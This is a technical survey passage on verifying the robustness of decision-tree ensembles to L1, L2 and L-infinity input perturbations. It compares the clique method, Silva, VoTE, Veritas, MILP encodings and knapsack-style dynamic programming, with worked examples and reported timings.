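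The number of cliques can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so for large ensembles the method merges only small groups of trees. It finds the worst total score within each group and adds these scores to bound the score of the whole ensemble. The next level merges the groups. With eight trees and groups of two, there are four groups after the first level, two after the second and one after the third, when the result is exact. The verifier can stop at any level and still be sound, because ignoring conflicts between groups can only overestimate the attack.

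Suppose an input has $x_1 = 0$ and a score of 4, and the radius is 0.5. One tree lowers the score by 3 if $x_1 > 0.2$, and another lowers it by 3 if $x_1 \le -0.2$. The attacker can reach either leaf, so the bound without merging is $4 - 3 - 3 = -2$, and the verifier can't prove the input safe. But no input can reach both leaves, so after merging the two trees the lowest possible score is $4 - 3 = 1$.

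In the experiments, one or a few levels usually gave a useful bound. For a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s, the exact MILP method found that the smallest evading change averaged 0.057, and it took 23 seconds per image. The clique method proved an average lower bound of 0.046 in 0.6 seconds. For a 100-tree model of web spam data, the bound was looser, at about two thirds of the exact value. For a 300-tree model of particle physics data, the MILP method took 68 minutes per input and the clique method took 1.3 seconds. The clique method's times include a binary search over ten radii, while the MILP method computes the smallest change directly.

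Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that the method works for any box, not just a cube around the input. A defender can therefore give each feature its own limit, and set the limit to zero for features the attacker cannot change. They used this to let one pixel of an image vary at a time while holding the others fixed. But each limit still applies to its feature separately, so no choice of limits produces a budget shared across features.

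### How the shortcut fails under L1 and L2

Suppose the input is at the origin, the L1 budget is 1, and two regions are defined by $x_1 \ge 0.6$ and $x_2 \ge 0.6$. The attacker can reach the first region at (0.6, 0) and the second at (0, 0.6), both at L1 distance 0.6. The two regions also overlap, so each pair among the L1 ball and the two regions intersects. But the nearest point in both regions is (0.6, 0.6), at L1 distance 1.2, so no input within the budget lies in both.

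With an L2 radius of 0.8, an attacker can again reach each region separately, since each is 0.6 away, but can't reach (0.6, 0.6), which is $\sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.85, away. The L-infinity distance to that point is only 0.6, so an L-infinity attacker who can reach each region separately can also reach both at once.

Without changes, the clique method stays sound here but is no longer complete, even with unlimited time. Suppose the score is 3 at the origin and each of two stumps lowers it by 2 when its feature reaches 0.6. Both lower leaves pass the first filter and overlap, so they form a clique with a score of −1. The verifier reports a possible attack, although an L1 attacker with radius 1 can only bring the score down to 1.

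Testing triples or larger sets of leaves would not fix this in general. Suppose an L1 attacker with radius 1 must move each of ten features by 0.105 to reach its threshold. Reaching any nine thresholds takes a total change of 0.945, which is within the radius, but reaching all ten takes 1.05. Testing every set of nine leaves would therefore miss the conflict. The same happens under L2 when each feature must move by 0.32, because the squared changes sum to 0.92 for nine features and 1.02 for ten, and the limit is 1.

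The verifier can fix this by measuring the distance again after each merge. A merged region is still a box, so the closer-end rule gives its distance from the input in about $d$ steps, and the verifier can discard the region if that distance exceeds the radius. Wang and colleagues extended the clique method to other norms in this way. The verifier must measure the distance to the merged box because adding up the distances to its leaves can count the same change twice. For example, if the input has $x_1 = 0$ and two leaves both require only $x_1 \ge 0.6$, the attacker can reach both by moving that feature 0.6, but the sum would be 1.2.

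### Silva

Abstract interpretation proves properties of a program by running it once on a simple description of a whole set of inputs, rather than on every possible input. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) applies this technique to random forests and boosted trees with a tool called Silva, which uses boxes to describe sets of inputs.

Silva starts with a box that contains everything the attacker can reach. It finds the leaves in each tree that overlap the box and uses their scores to compute a score range for each label. If four labels have the ranges 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4, only the first and third can win, because the third always scores at least 5. If the original label is the only possible winner, the box is safe. If it cannot win, every input in the box changes the prediction. Otherwise, Silva splits the box along the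 leaf regions of the next tree and tests each piece.

The paper proves that the check is sound whenever the starting box encloses the attacker's ball. It also proves that the check is complete if the starting description matches the ball exactly and that kind of description can represent every cut the trees make. A box meets both conditions for an L-infinity ball, but only the first for an L1 or L2 ball, because the smallest enclosing box has corners that the attacker cannot reach. The ball's share of the box shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. An L1 ball fills half of its box with two features but only one part in 3.6 million with ten, while an L2 ball fills about 79% with two features and 0.25% with ten.

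Ranzato and Zanella mention richer descriptions, such as octagons and octahedra, for trees whose tests combine several features. An octahedron can represent an L1 ball exactly, but it needs one inequality for every combination of signs, or $2^d$ for $d$ features. No finite list of linear inequalities describes an L2 ball exactly.

A solution that takes less computation is to keep the boxes and store the ball separately. Each box then represents only the part of it that lies within the ball, and Silva would discard a box if its nearest point to the original input is beyond the budget. Splitting such a set at a threshold gives another box intersected with the same ball, so the conditions of the completeness theorem still hold. Supporting L1 and L2 would require a distance check but no new theory.

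The repository for the tree verifier *Silva* (abstract-machine-learning, 2019) lists L-infinity as the only norm, and intervals and boxes as the available ways to describe a perturbation. A user can also load a perturbation from a file, but Silva would still have to describe it with boxes. The documentation claims completeness only for L-infinity attacks on trees that test one feature at a time.

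### VoTE

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), which also cuts the input space into smaller and smaller boxes. Its core computes the boxes and their outputs, and a separate property checker decides whether those outputs are acceptable. The built-in robustness checker covers a cube around the input, but users can write their own checkers in Python.

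Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) set out the algorithm formally in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*. For each box, the core computes a range that contains all possible outputs, then passes the box and the range to the checker. The checker returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". If it returns "unsure", the core picks a tree, splits the box along that tree's leaf regions and calls itself on each piece with the remaining trees. Once no trees remain, the output is exact.

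VoTE has no checker for L1 or L2 budgets, but one could be added without changing the core. The search would start from a box around the ball. The checker would return "pass" for any box whose nearest point is outside the budget. For a box that meets the ball, it would return "pass" if the right label wins for every output in the range, "fail" if it loses for every output, and "unsure" otherwise. A "fail" would always be genuine, because the box contains at least one input within the budget and all its inputs get the wrong label.

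*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) classes both VoTE and Silva as complete, but either tool can run out of time or memory before reaching an answer. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran both on identical models of handwritten digits and found that VoTE was usually somewhat faster and used far less memory. For a forest of 75 trees with depth 5, VoTE used 68 MB and Silva 51 GB, and with a limit of 60 seconds per image, VoTE left 84 images undecided and Silva 91. Ranzato and Zanella had earlier found Silva faster on most of their larger models, but they trained separate models for each tool.

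Adding a distance check might not make L1 verification as fast as these L-infinity runs. Both comparisons let the attacker change each pixel by one grey level out of 255. Changing all 784 pixels by one level has an L1 size of 784. An L1 attacker with that budget could instead turn three pixels from black to white, which uses 765 of it. The enclosing box would then contain every possible image, and the distance check would have to discard most of it.

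### Veritas

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) replaces the clique method's level-by-level merging with a guided search. Its tool, Veritas, looks for the input with the highest output, where a high output means the wrong label. It builds cliques one leaf at a time. For each partial clique, it adds the scores of the chosen leaves to the best score in each remaining tree among the leaves that overlap the current region. It always selects the partial clique with the highest total to extend next. Since this total is never lower than the output the clique can lead to, the first complete clique selected has the highest output.

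If the search runs out of time, the highest total still on the list is an upper bound on the output. A variant of the search gives less weight to the estimate and finds complete cliques sooner, producing concrete inputs and a lower bound. In a test on 50 boosted trees for handwritten digits, Devos and colleagues computed 12,600 bounds with both Veritas and the clique method. Veritas reached the clique method's best bound faster in 98% of cases, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

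The paper poses its robustness task in L-infinity, but it also describes a constraint function that accepts or rejects partial cliques during the search. The function may accept a partial clique only if some allowed input reaches all of its leaves, and once it rejects a partial clique, it must also reject every extension. For L1 and L2, testing the distance from the input to the current region meets both conditions. Adding a leaf can only shrink the region, so the distance never decreases.

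One of the experiments already uses a shared budget. A model predicts how many views a YouTube video will get from the words in its title and description, and Veritas searches for the $k$ extra words that raise the prediction most. For a video with the words "live", "breaking", "news" and "war", adding "big" and "trailers" raised the predicted views by two orders of magnitude. Each word is a yes/no feature, so adding $k$ words is a change of size $k$ in L0 and L1, and $\sqrt{k}$ in L2.

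For numeric features, L1 and L2 need only the distance test, though the search may take longer. The optimistic estimate considers each remaining tree separately, so it lets the attacker use the same budget several times. The result is still correct, but the estimate is less helpful. A later implementation of Veritas for models with more than two classes is narrower than the original design because its query language allows only box constraints, according to *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

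### Solvers and program analysis

Some verifiers translate the ensemble into a formula and pass it to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a general-purpose tool that decides whether a formula mixing logic and arithmetic has a solution. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe two such verifiers: VeriGB, which checks boosted trees, and a tool by Devos, Meert and Davis, which divides the input space into regions and checks them in parallel.

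Nothing in this approach depends on the attacker's ball being a box. An L1 budget takes one extra variable $u_i$ per feature, with

$$u_i \ge x'_i - x_i, \qquad u_i \ge x_i - x'_i, \qquad \sum_i u_i \le \varepsilon.$$

Solvers handle the squares in an L2 budget much less well than linear terms, but the formula can avoid them. The model's output depends only on which thresholds each feature lies between, and each such interval has a fixed smallest distance from the original value. The formula can therefore select one interval per feature and add up the squared distances as constants. Solver-based verifiers can support both L1 and L2 budgets with a suitable encoding, as the MILP method shows.

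Program analysis can also handle a shared budget directly. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) models the attacker as a small program with a budget and a list of permitted changes, each of which uses a set amount of that budget. For example, an attacker with a budget of 10 may use 5 units to lower the first feature by up to 1, or 4 units to raise the second by up to 1. The tool, TreeCert, also translates the tree into a program and analyses the two programs together. If each change used budget in proportion to its size, the rules would approximate an L1 budget.

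TreeCert is sound but not complete. On cases small enough for an exact calculation, it overestimated the error rate under attack by at most 0.02. It covers only single trees. The three researchers describe extending it to ensembles as an engineering task and leave it for later. This may be optimistic, because the exact problem becomes NP-hard for ensembles.

### Which verifiers support which norms

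The table also includes CARVE and CARVE-GBM, which Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues developed for large-spread ensembles. The budget column refers to the published methods.

| Verifier | Method | Models | Budgets | Complete? | What L1 and L2 would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | mixed-integer program | tree ensembles | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity | yes, if the solver finishes | already supported |
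| Clique method | graph of overlapping leaves | tree ensembles | L-infinity, any box | only after merging all trees | a distance check after each merge |
| Extended clique method | the same, with distance checks | tree ensembles | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity | only after merging all trees | already supported |
| Silva | abstract interpretation with boxes | random forests, boosted trees | L-infinity | yes | a distance check |
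| VoTE | partition refinement | random forests, boosted trees | L-infinity | yes | a user-written checker |
| Veritas | heuristic search | random forests, boosted trees | L-infinity, other constraints | yes, if the search finishes | a constraint function |
| TreeCert | program analysis | single trees | total cost of permitted changes | no | rules that approximate the norm |
| CARVE | check for large-spread ensembles | majority-vote ensembles | any norm | yes | already supported |
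| CARVE-GBM | check for large-spread ensembles | boosted trees | L-infinity in linear time, L0, L1 and L2 in pseudo-polynomial time | yes, for L-infinity | already supported |

Restricting verification to large-spread ensembles makes it much faster. Calzavara and colleagues report that CARVE checked a full test set of handwritten digits in 129 seconds, while Silva took four hours on a conventional ensemble and left some images undecided.

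### Geometry, code and habit

Geometry explains why the first box-based verifiers did not support L1 and L2 automatically, but it is a weak explanation for tools that came after 2020, when Wang and colleagues published the distance check. To support these norms, Silva, VoTE and Veritas would mostly need more code. Few people may have felt the need to write it, because researchers in this field usually test in L-infinity.

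The restriction to L-infinity seems to come partly from work on neural networks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose L-infinity because it is "widely used in recent studies", and judging by their titles, two of the three studies they cite for this are about neural networks. Ranzato and Zanella call it the most common choice and cite a paper on attacking neural networks. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani reused Silva's models, radius and time limit to make their results comparable. They note that the field had no established competition for verifiers, and the closest thing they mention is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library for evaluating learning and verification algorithms. Without a common benchmark, the easiest way to compare a new tool with an old one is to repeat the old experiment, including its norm.

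The focus on L-infinity has even affected how researchers describe earlier work. Wang and colleagues write that all previous studies considered only L-infinity, but Kantchelian and colleagues had used the MILP method with four norms in 2016, and Wang and colleagues compare their own L1 results with that method's.

The clearest case of choosing L-infinity by convention is *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025), which compared ways of training robust tree models on six datasets, including credit, fraud and malware records. It verified the models with the MILP method, so neither geometry nor a lack of theory ruled out L1 or L2. The paper used L-infinity "because it is the most studied", while noting growing interest in other distances, especially for tabular data. The choice is partly justified because several of the training methods target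 L-infinity attacks, and testing in another norm would disadvantage them. Zaro's study of intrusion detectors also used L-infinity, even though an attacker who disguises traffic may well face a limit on the total change.

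## How can L1 and L2 robustness be checked on an ordinary ensemble?

The MILP method of Kantchelian and colleagues covers all four norms and works on any ensemble whose trees test one feature at a time. It gives the exact answer if the solver finishes, but that can take from a hundredth of a second to more than a day. In 2020, Wang and colleagues published two faster methods, one for stumps and one for deeper trees. Both are sound but incomplete.

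### The variables and constraints

The program that Kantchelian and colleagues give to the solver has two main kinds of variable. The predicate variables record the outcomes of the tests in the trees. Each distinct test gets one binary variable $q$, which is 1 if the altered input has passed the threshold and 0 if not, and trees that share a test share the variable. (The original paper uses 1 for values below the threshold, which only reverses the inequalities.) A feature that has passed a high threshold has also passed every lower one, so for a feature with thresholds $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K$ the program requires

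$$q_1 \ge q_2 \ge \dots \ge q_K.$$

These $K-1$ inequalities rule out every contradictory set of outcomes for the feature.

The leaf variables record which leaf the altered input reaches in each tree. The two-feature tree from the first section has three leaves: one for $x_1 > 10$, and an upper and a lower one for $x_1 \le 10$, split at $x_2 = 5$. Let $q_1$ be 1 if $x_1 > 10$, let $q_2$ be 1 if $x_2 > 5$, and call the leaf variables $l_{\text{right}}$, $l_{\text{upper}}$ and $l_{\text{lower}}$. The constraints are

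$$l_{\text{right}} + l_{\text{upper}} + l_{\text{lower}} = 1, \qquad q_1 = l_{\text{right}}, \qquad l_{\text{upper}} \le q_2 \le 1 - l_{\text{lower}}.$$

The first constraint selects exactly one leaf, and the others require the test results to match the path to that leaf. The root test has an equation because every input goes through it, while the second test has inequalities because an input with $x_1 > 10$ never reaches it, so $q_2$ can be either 0 or 1 for that input.

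The test outcomes determine the leaf. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are both 0, for example, $l_{\text{right}}$ and $l_{\text{upper}}$ must be 0, which leaves $l_{\text{lower}} = 1$. The program can therefore declare the leaf variables as real numbers between 0 and 1 and let the solver search only over the test outcomes. Kantchelian and colleagues chose this formulation because it shortens the search.

The last constraint requires a misclassification. It multiplies each leaf variable by its leaf's score, sums the products over all trees, and requires the total to have the wrong sign. For the input (13, 9), which has label +1, this gives $l_{\text{right}} + l_{\text{upper}} - l_{\text{lower}} \le 0$, and the only whole-number solution is $l_{\text{lower}} = 1$.

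The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's, and it can include constraints that rule out impossible inputs. If several yes/no features encode one category, such as employer, requiring exactly one of their variables to equal 1 stops the solver from returning a record with two employers or none.

### Squared changes without a quadratic solver

Kantchelian and colleagues use the closer-end rule to handle L2 distance without a solver that can minimise a sum of squares. Once the test outcomes are fixed, each feature must lie in a known interval between two thresholds, and the rule gives the smallest change that puts it there. A feature with $K$ thresholds has only $K+1$ such changes, one per interval. They are all known in advance, so the program can square them before the solver starts.

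Suppose a feature has the value 0 and thresholds at 1 and 2. Its squared change is 0 if it passes neither threshold, 1 if it passes the first and 4 if it passes both. The expression $q_1 + 3q_2$ takes exactly these values, and it is linear. For thresholds above the original value, at distances $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$ from it, the general form is

$$\sum_i \left(c_i^p - c_{i-1}^p\right) q_i, \qquad c_0 = 0,$$

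with $p = 1$ for L1 and $p = 2$ for L2. Thresholds below the original value work in the same way, with $1 - q_i$ in place of $q_i$. The program minimises the sum over all features, and for L2 the square root of the result is the distance. L0 is simpler still, since only the nearest threshold on each side gets a weight, which is 1.

The L-infinity distance is a maximum over features rather than a sum, so it needs one extra variable $b$. For each feature, a constraint requires that feature's L1 expression to be at most $b$, and the solver minimises $b$.

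Since each threshold has its own weight, the weights don't have to come from a norm. Chen and colleagues used the program to attack a detector of spam links on Twitter, with an L1 budget that multiplies each feature's change by one factor if the feature increases and another if it decreases.

### The program for three stumps

In the example with three stumps, the score is 8 and must fall below 0. Passing the first threshold, at 0.6, lowers it by 7, and passing either of the others, at 0.5, lowers it by 5. For a stump, the two leaf variables are just $q$ and $1 - q$, so we can leave them out. All the drops are whole numbers, so the total drop must be at least 9, and the constraint in every norm is

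$$7q_1 + 5q_2 + 5q_3 \ge 9, \qquad q_1, q_2, q_3 \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Only the quantity to minimise differs:

- L1: $0.6q_1 + 0.5q_2 + 0.5q_3$
- L2, squared: $0.36q_1 + 0.25q_2 + 0.25q_3$
- L-infinity: $b$, with the added constraints $0.6q_1 \le b$, $0.5q_2 \le b$ and $0.5q_3 \le b$

In each norm, the solution is the attack from the second section, which crosses the second and third thresholds. Its distance is 1.0 in L1, 0.707 in L2 and 0.5 in L-infinity.

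A solver finds this attack by branch and bound. It first lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. In L1, the best fractional solution passes the first threshold fully and the second by two fifths, for a distance of 0.8. No real attack can have a smaller distance, so this step already proves the input safe at a radius of, say, 0.75. To find the exact minimum, the solver picks a fractional variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and repeats this in each branch. It drops a branch that has no solution or whose fractional optimum is no better than the best attack found so far.

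If the solver is interrupted, the lowest fractional optimum among the open branches is still a lower bound on the smallest evading change, so the solver can certify a smaller radius than a full run would. Checking a fixed radius can also be quicker than searching for the minimum, since the solver can stop as soon as this bound exceeds the radius or it finds an attack within the radius.

How much searching is needed depends partly on how close the first fractional answer is to the true distance. For the three stumps, it is 80% of the true distance in L1 and 95% in L2, but only 57% in L-infinity, where a fractional attacker can move all three features about halfway at once and only the largest move counts toward the distance.

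### How long the solver takes

L-infinity is also the slowest norm to check on real models. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) ran the MILP method on boosted ensembles for nine datasets, using the commercial solver Gurobi with 20 threads. The table shows the average time per input for six of the datasets.

| Task | Trees | Depth | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
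|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 4 | 6 | 0.012 s | 0.011 s | 0.013 s |
| diabetes | 20 | 5 | 0.08 s | 0.06 s | 0.08 s |
| engine misfires | 60 | 8 | 3.3 s | 2.2 s | 6.6 s |
| handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000 | 4 | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 29 s |
| ten handwritten digits | 400 | 8 | 57 s | 33 s | 375 s |
| ten types of clothing | 400 | 8 | 70 s | 49 s | 15 min |

The tree counts for the last two rows cover only the two classes involved in an attack. L-infinity took longer than L1 on all nine datasets, though the difference was negligible on the smallest models. With 300 trees on particle physics data, an input took 25 minutes in L1 and 52 minutes in L-infinity. The looser fractional solutions are a likely reason, although Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this. L1 and L2 are harder than L-infinity for stumps because of the knapsack argument, but the shared budget does not seem to slow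 an exact solver on deep trees and may even help it.

These are averages, and some models take far longer. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6, for 2s and 6s, against L0 attacks, and the solver was still opening new branches after a day on a six-core machine. Zhang and colleagues solved the L1 problem for another robustly trained ensemble of 1,000 trees, for the same two digits, in an average of 23 seconds per image, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. They had a newer solver and more threads, but how a model is trained also seems to matter. Their robustly trained models took longer in L1 than their ordinary ones on six of the nine datasets, and on the ten digits the time rose from 57 seconds to 13 minutes.

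*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent timings for L1. It studies counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest change to a loan application that would get it approved. With two classes, this is the same problem as finding the smallest evading change. On random forests of 100 trees with depth 5, a MILP formulation called OCEAN took a median of 6 to 62 seconds per record, depending on the dataset, while the paper's own method, CPCF, took 1.4 to 12 seconds. Both times include building the program, and without that step the two methods were about equally fast. Both solved more than 99% of the queries within the 15-minute limit.

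CPCF uses constraint programming, in which the solver keeps a list of possible values for each variable and removes those that cannot be part of a solution. Each numeric feature becomes an integer that identifies an interval between thresholds, and a table lists how much moving to each interval adds to the objective. Switching from L1 to L2 only changes the table's entries. OCEAN becomes a quadratic program under L2, where CPCF's lead over it was especially large on datasets with many numeric features. Not all MILP methods share this drawback, because the weights of Kantchelian and colleagues keep the L2 program linear.

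A MaxSAT solver was the fastest method for forests that take a majority vote. It satisfies every required logical clause while minimising the total weight of the optional clauses it breaks. The version Khouna and colleagues tested supports L1 but not L2. Its weights are the gaps between neighbouring thresholds, so replacing them with differences of squares should extend it to L2.

Gerlach and colleagues solved the 2016 program in L-infinity with SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single core. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. The time rose exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Random forests took roughly ten times as long as boosted ensembles. Zhang and colleagues had found that forests were faster. On the ten digits, an L2 check took 4.6 seconds for a forest and 33 seconds for a boosted ensemble with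 the same number and depth of trees. Gerlach and colleagues tuned the size of each model separately, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of ensemble type from that of size.

Numerical precision also limits how exact these checks are. A solver such as Gurobi works with rounded numbers and accepts constraint violations within a small tolerance. Khouna and colleagues tightened the tolerance to $10^{-9}$ and required the new class to win by at least $10^{-7}$. This margin is harmless for an explanation, but in a certificate it leaves a small gap in the proof, because the program ignores attacks that win by less. A certificate needs to also count inputs where the new class loses by up to the margin.

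### Dynamic programming for stumps

For sums of stumps, Wang and colleagues replace the solver with the table method for knapsack problems. Let $g_j$ be the part of the score that depends on feature $j$, and let $C(\delta, j)$ be its lowest value when the feature changes by less than $\delta$. Let $D(\varepsilon, j)$ be the lowest score an attacker can reach by using a budget of $\varepsilon$ on the first $j$ features. Adding one more feature gives

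$$D(\varepsilon, j+1) = \min_{0 \le \delta \le \varepsilon} \; D(\varepsilon - \delta, j) + C(\delta, j+1).$$

The attacker uses $\delta$ on the new feature and makes the best use of the rest on the earlier ones. This is difficult to compute because $\delta$ can be any real number, and the number of different amounts left over can double with each feature.

The practical version allows only budgets that are multiples of a step $\nu$:

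$$\tilde D(a\nu, j+1) = \min_{b \in \{1, \dots, a\}} \; \tilde D\big((a - b + 1)\nu, j\big) + C(b\nu, j+1).$$

The "+1" keeps the method sound. Suppose the step is 0.2 and the attacker changes a feature by 0.5. This is between 0.4 and 0.6, so $b = 3$, and $C$ allows any change below 0.6. The true remaining budget, the budget minus 0.5, is not in the table, so the recursion uses the next entry up, the budget minus 0.4. The attacker modeled by the table therefore always has at least as much freedom as the real one. The recursion subtracts the size of each change, rounded down to a multiple of the step, and subtracts nothing for an unchanged feature.

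This table shows the results for the three stumps at an L1 radius of 0.9, with a step of 0.2. Each entry is the lowest score the recursion finds for a total change below the column heading.

| Features included | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| first | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| first and second | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

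A radius of 0.9 falls in the last column, where the score is −2, so the method cannot prove the input safe, although it is. The table records each change of 0.5 as 0.4, so passing the second and third thresholds seems to require a total change of 0.8 when it really requires 1.0. With a step of 0.1, the table records a change of 0.5 as the full 0.5. After passing one threshold, the attacker has less than 0.5 left and cannot pass another. The lowest score is then 1, so the input is certified.

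For L2, the table has to add up squared changes. At a radius of 0.7, the squared radius is 0.49, and crossing the three thresholds takes squared changes of 0.36, 0.25 and 0.25. A step of 0.1 rounds both 0.25s down to 0.2, which produces another false alarm. A step of 0.05 leaves them unchanged, and the check certifies the input. Adding the unsquared changes would be unsound. At an L2 radius of 0.8, crossing the second and third thresholds would appear to need a total change of 1.0, which exceeds the radius, although their true L2 distance is only 0.707.

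Wang and colleagues give a running time of order $Pd + T$ for $T$ stumps, $d$ features and $P$ steps. This looks too low, because each of the $Pd$ entries is a minimum over all the levels the feature can reach, which makes the total closer to $P(d + T)$. The method is fast either way. At a radius of 0.3 and a step of 0.005, the table has 61 columns, and 20 stumps use at most 20 features, so at most about 1,200 entries matter.

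### The clique method with a shared budget

The table method relies on splitting the score into one part per feature, which is impossible for deeper trees. For these, Wang and colleagues extended the clique method, which searches for overlapping leaves from different trees. Their version first discards every leaf whose region is farther from the input than the radius. It then divides the trees into small groups and lists the combinations of overlapping leaves within each group. The leaf regions in each combination intersect in a box, and the method discards the combination if this box is farther from the input than the radius. Adding the worst remaining score from each group gives a bound on the score of the whole ensemble. As in the original method, merging the groups level by level tightens the bound.

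The distance check makes each group's worst score exact, but the changes behind these scores can together exceed the allowed radius. Suppose the L1 radius is 0.9, and we put the first two stumps of the example in one group and the third in another. The first group can lower the score by at most 7, since passing both of its thresholds would take a change of 1.1. The second group can lower it by 5. The bound is $8 - 7 - 5 = -4$, so the verifier fails to prove the input safe, although the changes for the two groups add up to 1.1, which is more than the radius allows. Merging all three stumps into one group gives the correct worst score of 1.

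Under L-infinity, groups conflict only if they require incompatible values of the same feature, but under L1 and L2 they can conflict even if they share no features.

The loss can be large. Suppose an attacker must move each of $m$ features by $t$ to change the prediction, and each feature belongs to a different group. The smallest such change has size $mt$ in L1, $\sqrt{m}\,t$ in L2 and $t$ in L-infinity. The verifier proves safety only up to $t$ in all three norms, because at that radius it lets the attacker move the feature in every group by $t$. It therefore understates the safe radius by a factor of $m$ in L1 and $\sqrt{m}$ in L2.

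Running the dynamic program over the groups instead of the features would make the groups share one budget, but this is sound only if no feature can be used against more than one group, which ordinary training does not ensure. If a change to one feature helps the attacker against two groups, the table would count that change twice and could miss a real attack.

### Accuracy and speed on small models

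Wang and colleagues compared both their methods with the MILP method under L1 budgets. The models had 20 stumps or 20 trees and were trained with a method designed for L-infinity robustness. For the trees, the clique method used two levels of merging and groups of three. Each pair of verified errors in the table gives the MILP result first.

| Task | L1 radius | Verified error, stumps | Speedup | Verified error, trees | Speedup |
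|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 0.3 | 10.94%, 10.94% | 120 | 8.03%, 8.03% | 3 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 35.06%, 35.06% | 40 | 33.12%, 33.12% | 2 |
| images of shoes | 0.1 | 10.45%, 10.55% | 81 | 10%, 10% | 8 |
| handwritten 1s and 5s | 0.3 | 3.30%, 3.35% | 71 | 4.20%, 4.20% | 8 |
| handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 9.64%, 9.69% | 82 | 8.60%, 8.80% | 8 |

The dynamic program was much more accurate than guaranteed. With 20 stumps and a step of 0.005, rounding can make an attack look up to 0.1 smaller than it is, which is a third of the radius used on the digits. In practice, rounding left about one extra image out of 1,990 uncertified on the 2s and 6s. The speedup matters most for training, where the check has to run many times. The solver is fast enough for a one-off check of models this small.

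The close match on trees is weaker evidence because the ensemble has only 20 trees. Two levels of merging leave three groups, so the bound allows the attacker to use the budget at most three times. With the same settings, an ensemble of 1,000 trees would still have 112 groups.

The radii were also so small that sharing the budget among features may hardly have mattered. Wang and colleagues also report L-infinity errors for stump models trained in the same way, and on the breast cancer and diabetes data these equal the L1 errors at the same radius. An attacker who could change every feature by 0.3 thus caused no more errors in the breast cancer model than one who could change them by 0.3 in total. On the three image tasks the two errors differ by about one percentage point. In one case the L1 error is higher, which is impossible for a single model, so the two sets of results may not describe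 exactly the same models. A test in which sharing matters would need larger L1 radii, but at a radius of 1.0 the L1 error of the breast cancer stumps was 99.27%, which leaves almost no safe inputs for comparing verifiers.

The comparison also doesn't cover L2. Wang and colleagues report L2 errors for models they trained, but they don't report L2 running times or compare their faster methods' L2 results with exact ones.

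### Looser bounds on larger models

Zhang and colleagues ran the extended clique method on their larger ensembles too, in all three norms. The table shows how much of the exact average distance the method proved.

| Task | Trees | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 4 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| diabetes | 20 | 75% | 79% | 84% |
| engine misfires | 60 | 73% | 70% | 87% |
| handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 82% |
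| ten handwritten digits | 400 | 6% | 30% | 79% |
| ten types of clothing | 400 | 7% | 27% | 92% |

On the 2s and 6s, the smallest evading change averaged 0.568 in L1, 0.183 in L2 and 0.065 in L-infinity. The proved bounds were almost the same in every norm (0.057, 0.058 and 0.053), as expected if each group can use the whole budget. The bound is too low by a factor of 10 in L1 and 3.2 in L2. Since 3.2 is close to the square root of 10, this is consistent with attacks spread evenly over about ten pixels, though the match is only approximate because the averages come from different numbers of images. A total change of 0.053 cannot move any pixel by more than 0.053, so the L-infinity bound already implies most of the L1 bound, and the extension to L1 added very little on this model.

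Robust training reduces the gap between the proven and exact distances but doesn't close it. On a robustly trained model for the same two digits, the method proved an L1 distance of 0.381, which is 21% of the exact distance of 1.78.

The clique method's speed advantage is also less consistent in L1. On the ordinary model for the 2s and 6s, it took 1.2 seconds and the exact solver took 2.5. On the diabetes and spam web page data, the exact solver was faster. The clique method was much faster only on the hardest models, such as the one for particle physics, where it took 7 seconds and the solver took 25 minutes. On that model, the lower bound it proved was only about 15% of the exact L1 distance.

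Attacks come much closer to the exact values than these proofs do. Zhang and colleagues' attack starts from a misclassified input and repeatedly changes which leaf it reaches in one tree, choosing the change that brings the input closest to the original while keeping it misclassified. On the ordinary models, the L1 attacks it found were on average at most 1.65 times the smallest possible size, and it took less than half a second per input. For the 2s and 6s, the clique method gives a lower bound of 0.057 on the average smallest L1 change, and the attack gives an upper bound of 0.783. The true value is 0.568, so most of the uncertainty comes from the proof. For radii between those bounds, the MILP solver is the only one of these methods that can determine whether an attack exists.

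## Can a model be trained so that L1 and L2 checks become fast?

For a large ordinary ensemble, the exact solver may take minutes per input, and the fast L1 bound may be ten times too low. To avoid choosing between the two, Calzavara and colleagues change the model instead of the verifier. They restrict where trees may place their thresholds, so that an attacker's change to any one feature can affect at most one tree. If the trees vote, an exact check is fast in every norm. If the trees add up scores, L1 and L2 checks remain NP-hard, but solving them with a knapsack table has been fast at the radii tested so far.

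### The large-spread condition

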